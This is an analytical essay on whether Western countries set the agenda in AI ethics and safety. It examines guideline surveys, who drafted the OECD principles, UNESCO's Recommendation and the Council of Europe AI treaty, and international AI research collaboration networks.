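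Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's selection of papers may exaggerate the contrast. The ethics papers are the full output of two conferences, FAccT and AIES. The safety papers come from an earlier review and from selected laboratories and researchers, and exclude work on specific applications such as electrical grids. One of the two authors then assigned each paper to categories based on its title and abstract.

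The abstracts of safety and ethics papers have grown more similar in wording over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields may be converging, but also that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same.

The choice of field also affects which concerns a survey finds. Only three of the 200 guideline documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected deal mainly with long-term dangers such as misaligned advanced AI. Two came from academic institutions and one from a non-profit. Someone who read only guidelines might conclude that hardly anyone in the West worries about such dangers, while the safety papers would give the opposite impression.

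Neither set of papers in the ethics and safety comparison records authors' countries. Adding the countries would let researchers check whether Chinese safety papers have more in common with American safety papers or with Chinese ethics papers.

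## Does publishing the most mean setting the agenda?

A count of guidelines gives a company's one-page statement of principles the same weight as a text that 193 governments adopted. Perhaps nobody outside the company has read its statement, while governments on several continents may have built the shared text into their policies. A country's share of the documents could therefore be much larger or smaller than its influence. The history of the main international texts suggests that North America, Europe and a few rich countries elsewhere had the most influence on the list of principles. Other governments had more effect on what the principles require.

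### What would measure influence?

For research, citations between countries can help show who influences whom. If Brazilian papers on fairness cited American ones much more often than American papers cited Brazilian ones, even after adjusting for how many papers each country publishes, that would suggest that ideas mostly travel from the United States to Brazil. Citations are less useful for guidelines, which often borrow from each other without naming a source.

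Shared wording can reveal such borrowing. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, a study of the role of marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, Okolo and Raji (2026) find that the seven principles in the 2024 guide by the Southeast Asian group ASEAN resemble those of the OECD, and that Latin America's Santiago Declaration adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles. But someone who compared only vocabulary would overestimate the EU's influence on the African Union's AI strategy. The strategy shares some language with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, but it sorts risks differently. One of its categories is risks to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge.

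Adoption into law is stronger evidence, because laws change what people have to do. Okolo and Raji describe bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico that sort AI systems by level of risk, much as the AI Act does. None of the bills had become law when they wrote.

European rules could also spread through companies, even if no other government copies them. After the EU passed its data protection law, many firms rebuilt their systems to comply and used them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this will happen again. Christoph argues that an AI company can sell the same model worldwide but give the full EU paperwork only to European customers, so the rules needn't spread. Iradukunda disagrees, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

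Technical standards can have a similar effect. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and accredited firms certify organisations that follow it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that nearly all the accreditation bodies, certifying firms and certified organisations are in the Global North.

Another measure is who takes part in drafting a text. A country that takes part can propose wording and object to other proposals, though it may not succeed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count only two members from the Global South, Kenya and Singapore, among the eleven in the international network of AI safety institutes.

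Funders decide which work gets done, and sometimes how. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, assessed 13 AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with Germany's development agency. Eticas adapted its method to the agency's programme and did a lighter assessment instead of a full audit. It now argues that development funders should require independent audits, a recommendation it has an interest in because it does such audits itself. Its example still shows how a funder in one country can shape what people learn about AI in another. Governments in the South also choose what to fund. Brazil's national plan commits about $4.25 billion to AI through 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance.

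### Who wrote the OECD principles?

The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group on AI. According to the OECD (2024), the group had over 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's list of participants has 55 names.

| Members of the expert group | Number |
|---|---|
| National delegates from the United States, Canada and Europe | 17 |
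| National delegates from elsewhere | 14 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies | 9 |
| Invited experts | 13 |

The other 14 delegates came from South Korea, Australia, Japan, Russia, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. South Korea's vice-minister for science chaired the group. No delegation came from Africa, South America, China or India.

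The invited experts made the group more American. Harvard and MIT had two each, and OpenAI had one. IBM and Microsoft were among the four business representatives. USCIB, an American business association, wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the text. These companies did have the opportunity to do so, though USCIB, as a lobby group, has good reason to advertise its influence.

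The experts' proposal was only the basis for a draft that the committee's government delegates had ready in March 2019 (Informa Connect, 2019). The OECD Council, which consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, made the final decision (OECD, *Guidelines for ONE AI members*, 2024).

In May 2019 all 36 OECD member countries adopted the principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) reports. None of those six had a delegation in the expert group, though they may have had a say later. Egypt and Uruguay have since adopted the principles too, according to Okolo and Raji.

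The principles spread further in June 2019, when the G20, a group of large economies, based its own AI principles on them. The members that accepted the G20 principles included China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which together have about 40% of the world's people. These five countries had no delegation in the OECD's expert group and hadn't adopted the OECD's text in May.

This is good evidence that the OECD's members set the agenda for the G20, but weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind. The G20 principles aren't binding, so endorsing them commits a government to little. China published many similar principles around the same time, so it may have accepted the OECD's list because it already agreed with most of it.

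### How did UNESCO write its Recommendation?

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, involved many more countries. In March 2020 it appointed 24 experts to write a draft. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes the group as geographically balanced, with members from all of UNESCO's regions, but doesn't give the number from each. The experts elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as chair, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*.

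UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) gave the drafters background information and proposals for the content and structure of the recommendation. They produced a first version in about six weeks, working online because of the pandemic.

UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August 2020. It received more than 800 online responses and held regional meetings with over 500 participants, while partner organisations ran workshops for about 500 more people. Together these produced over 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The experts revised the text and sent it to governments in September.

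| Stage | Countries taking part |
|---|---|
| Written comments, late 2020 | 48 member states |
| Formal negotiations, April and June 2021 | 102 member states |
| Working sessions between the negotiations | 70 countries |
| Adoption, November 2021 | 193 member states |

UNESCO reports that all 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, meaning without a formal vote. But only a quarter of them had sent written comments on the draft, and just over half took part in the formal negotiations. Fewer states therefore helped write the text than adopted it. The United States, which wasn't a member at the time, attended as an observer.

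In the working sessions, delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 proposed amendments to 108 paragraphs. A Kuwaiti diplomat chaired the negotiations, and a Namibian official wrote the report on them.

### Did wider participation change the text?

The list of principles changed very little. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (May 2020) had twelve principles and the September draft had ten, because the experts moved diversity and human flourishing to the section on values. The ten include fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, which were already in the OECD's text. The main additions to the OECD's list were proportionality (using AI only as far as a legitimate aim requires), public awareness and the involvement of many groups in governance.

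What the text asks of people changed more.

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing code or datasets | Not usually part of transparency | May be necessary if serious harm to human rights is foreseeable | Governments kept this wording |
| Gender | Clauses in several policy areas | A policy area of its own | A policy area of its own |
| Value of living together | "Living in harmony" | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
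| OECD and EU frameworks | Named in the preamble | Named in the preamble | Not named |

The change on sharing code could matter a great deal to someone challenging an automated decision. The September draft also obliged the most technologically advanced countries to show solidarity with the least advanced. Both changes followed the public consultation, so the comments may have prompted them. But UNESCO's drafts don't record who proposed each change, so we can't credit either one to poorer countries.

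Governments made further changes in 2021. Iran and others wanted the text to recognise a right to development, which they thought especially important for developing countries, and as a compromise the preamble mentions the UN's 1986 declaration on that right. Russia got a statement added that countries apply the Recommendation voluntarily. Most governments rejected Iran's request to mention economic sanctions, and a proposal by Iran and Russia that human rights no longer take precedence. So wider participation didn't always move the text in the direction critics of Western dominance would want.

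Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through other people, reached the final text but isn't named there. When the UK asked during the negotiations where the paragraph on peaceful and interconnected societies came from, the answer was Ubuntu. The May 2020 version already had a sentence about every human belonging to a greater whole, so the idea entered the text before the consultation and the negotiations, while the experts were writing in a group with a South African chair. In this case, taking part in the drafting from the start probably mattered more than thousands of later comments.

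Western influence is also hard to see in the adopted Recommendation, and a count of its references would miss it. Earlier drafts named the OECD's principles, the EU's ethics guidelines and the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Governments acknowledged that the experts had based their work on these documents, but moved the names to an annex of the negotiation report to avoid long lists.

Even the complaint that poorer countries are underrepresented in the debate seems to have come from Europe. The preamble to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that their low representation could lead to neglect of local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness. Jobin and colleagues, who worked in Zurich, had expressed the same worry in very similar words in their 2019 survey of guidelines.

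On the whole, UNESCO's members endorsed a mostly familiar list of principles and expanded its recommendations for governments and companies. The list's familiarity doesn't prove that they had no choice, because the experts who wrote it came from all of UNESCO's regions, and people in many places may agree that AI should be safe and fair.

### Who negotiated the European treaty?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. It adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

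Eleven states from outside the organisation joined the negotiations. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay). Schwab and colleagues describe the other six as high-income OECD countries, which is true of Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States but not the Holy See. No country from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the Council had adopted the text.

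Taking part also didn't lead the Latin American countries to sign the treaty quickly. By July 2025 it had 16 signatories, and Okolo and Raji found no Global Majority country among them. It may still spread, since eight non-European countries signed the Council's older convention on data protection.

Okolo and Raji argue that marginalised countries should help start international agreements, instead of attending with little influence or signing a finished text. By that standard, UNESCO's process did best and the OECD's did badly. The European treaty involved parts of Latin America but not Africa.

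They also point to agreements that these countries started themselves. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund. Chile hosted the 2023 meeting that produced the Santiago Declaration. These agreements show that agenda-setting no longer happens only in Paris or Washington, though the Santiago Declaration still draws on UNESCO's earlier principles.

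### Two centres of AI research

A simple picture of Western dominance fits AI research less well. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses almost two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 to study which countries work together and cite each other.

Raw totals of joint papers would mostly reflect the size of the countries. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia. But France accounted for about 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and only 5% of Italy's, so its tie with Tunisia was stronger relative to Tunisia's size.

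Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each tie with what chance would produce. For every year, they generated 500 random networks in which each country kept, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers. They then calculated

$$z = \frac{w - E}{\sigma}$$

where *w* is the real number of joint papers between two countries, *E* is the average across the random networks and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the random networks vary. If two countries wrote 85 papers together, and the random networks averaged 40 with a standard deviation of 15, *z* would be 3. The researchers counted a tie as significant if *z* averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. They made a similar calculation for citations.

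The United States had significant collaboration ties with 46 countries on several continents, while China had such ties with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with historical links, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China have written more papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008, but fewer than their size would predict, and the shortfall has grown.

Gallo and colleagues also looked at how the ties of the 30 most productive countries changed between 2000 and 2021. They counted a country as moving closer to another if both collaboration and citations became stronger relative to chance.

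| Change in ties, 2000–2021 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | UK, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear change with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |

The researchers describe this as two poles, with developing countries and some developed ones integrating only with China. The claim about developing countries covers only those among the 30 biggest producers, which leaves out most poor countries. For Brazil, "only with China" means that its ties to the United States showed no clear trend, not that they disappeared. India's tie to the United States had weakened but was still significant in 2017–2021. When the researchers used a different version of their random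 networks, Australia moved closer to both China and the United States.

The results also describe change, so a country can move towards China while remaining closer to the United States. China has fewer significant partners, which suggests that the American network still reaches further.

The bigger problem for measuring influence is that Gallo and colleagues added together citations in both directions when they studied these trends. A stronger tie between Brazil and China could mean that Brazilian researchers cite more Chinese work, that Chinese researchers cite more Brazilian work, or both, so the results show which countries are connected but not which of them set the research questions.

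These patterns are still evidence against treating the West as a single centre. The UK and Germany have moved away from China, France and Italy have moved closer to it, and Europe's largest producers have moved away from one another. A researcher in Singapore or São Paulo also has a second large research community to work with.

### Are there two centres in ethics and alignment?

There's little reason to assume the same pattern applies to fairness research. China has a much smaller share of the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected than of AI papers in general, and its typical bias paper is cited less than that of most other large producers. A Brazilian team with Chinese partners in computer vision would find far fewer potential partners in China for fairness research.

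A second centre is more plausible in AI safety as ETO defines it. China is the second-largest producer there, and its articles are as likely as American ones to be among the most cited. The study by Gallo and colleagues is a poor guide to alignment in the narrow sense. It covers AI papers only through 2021, before much of the field's growth, and it relies on a scholarly database, while a lot of alignment research appears on forums and company websites.

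Repeating the study for fairness would be difficult because the literature is small. The 52 countries in Shrestha and colleagues' collection form 1,326 possible pairs, almost twice the number of papers. Most pairs would have no joint papers, so chance would explain nearly any pattern. ETO's roughly 56,000 safety articles would be enough for a useful test. Researchers could count citations in each direction separately to see whether Chinese safety papers cite American ones more than the reverse, and whether researchers in other countries cite Chinese or American papers when they choose a problem.
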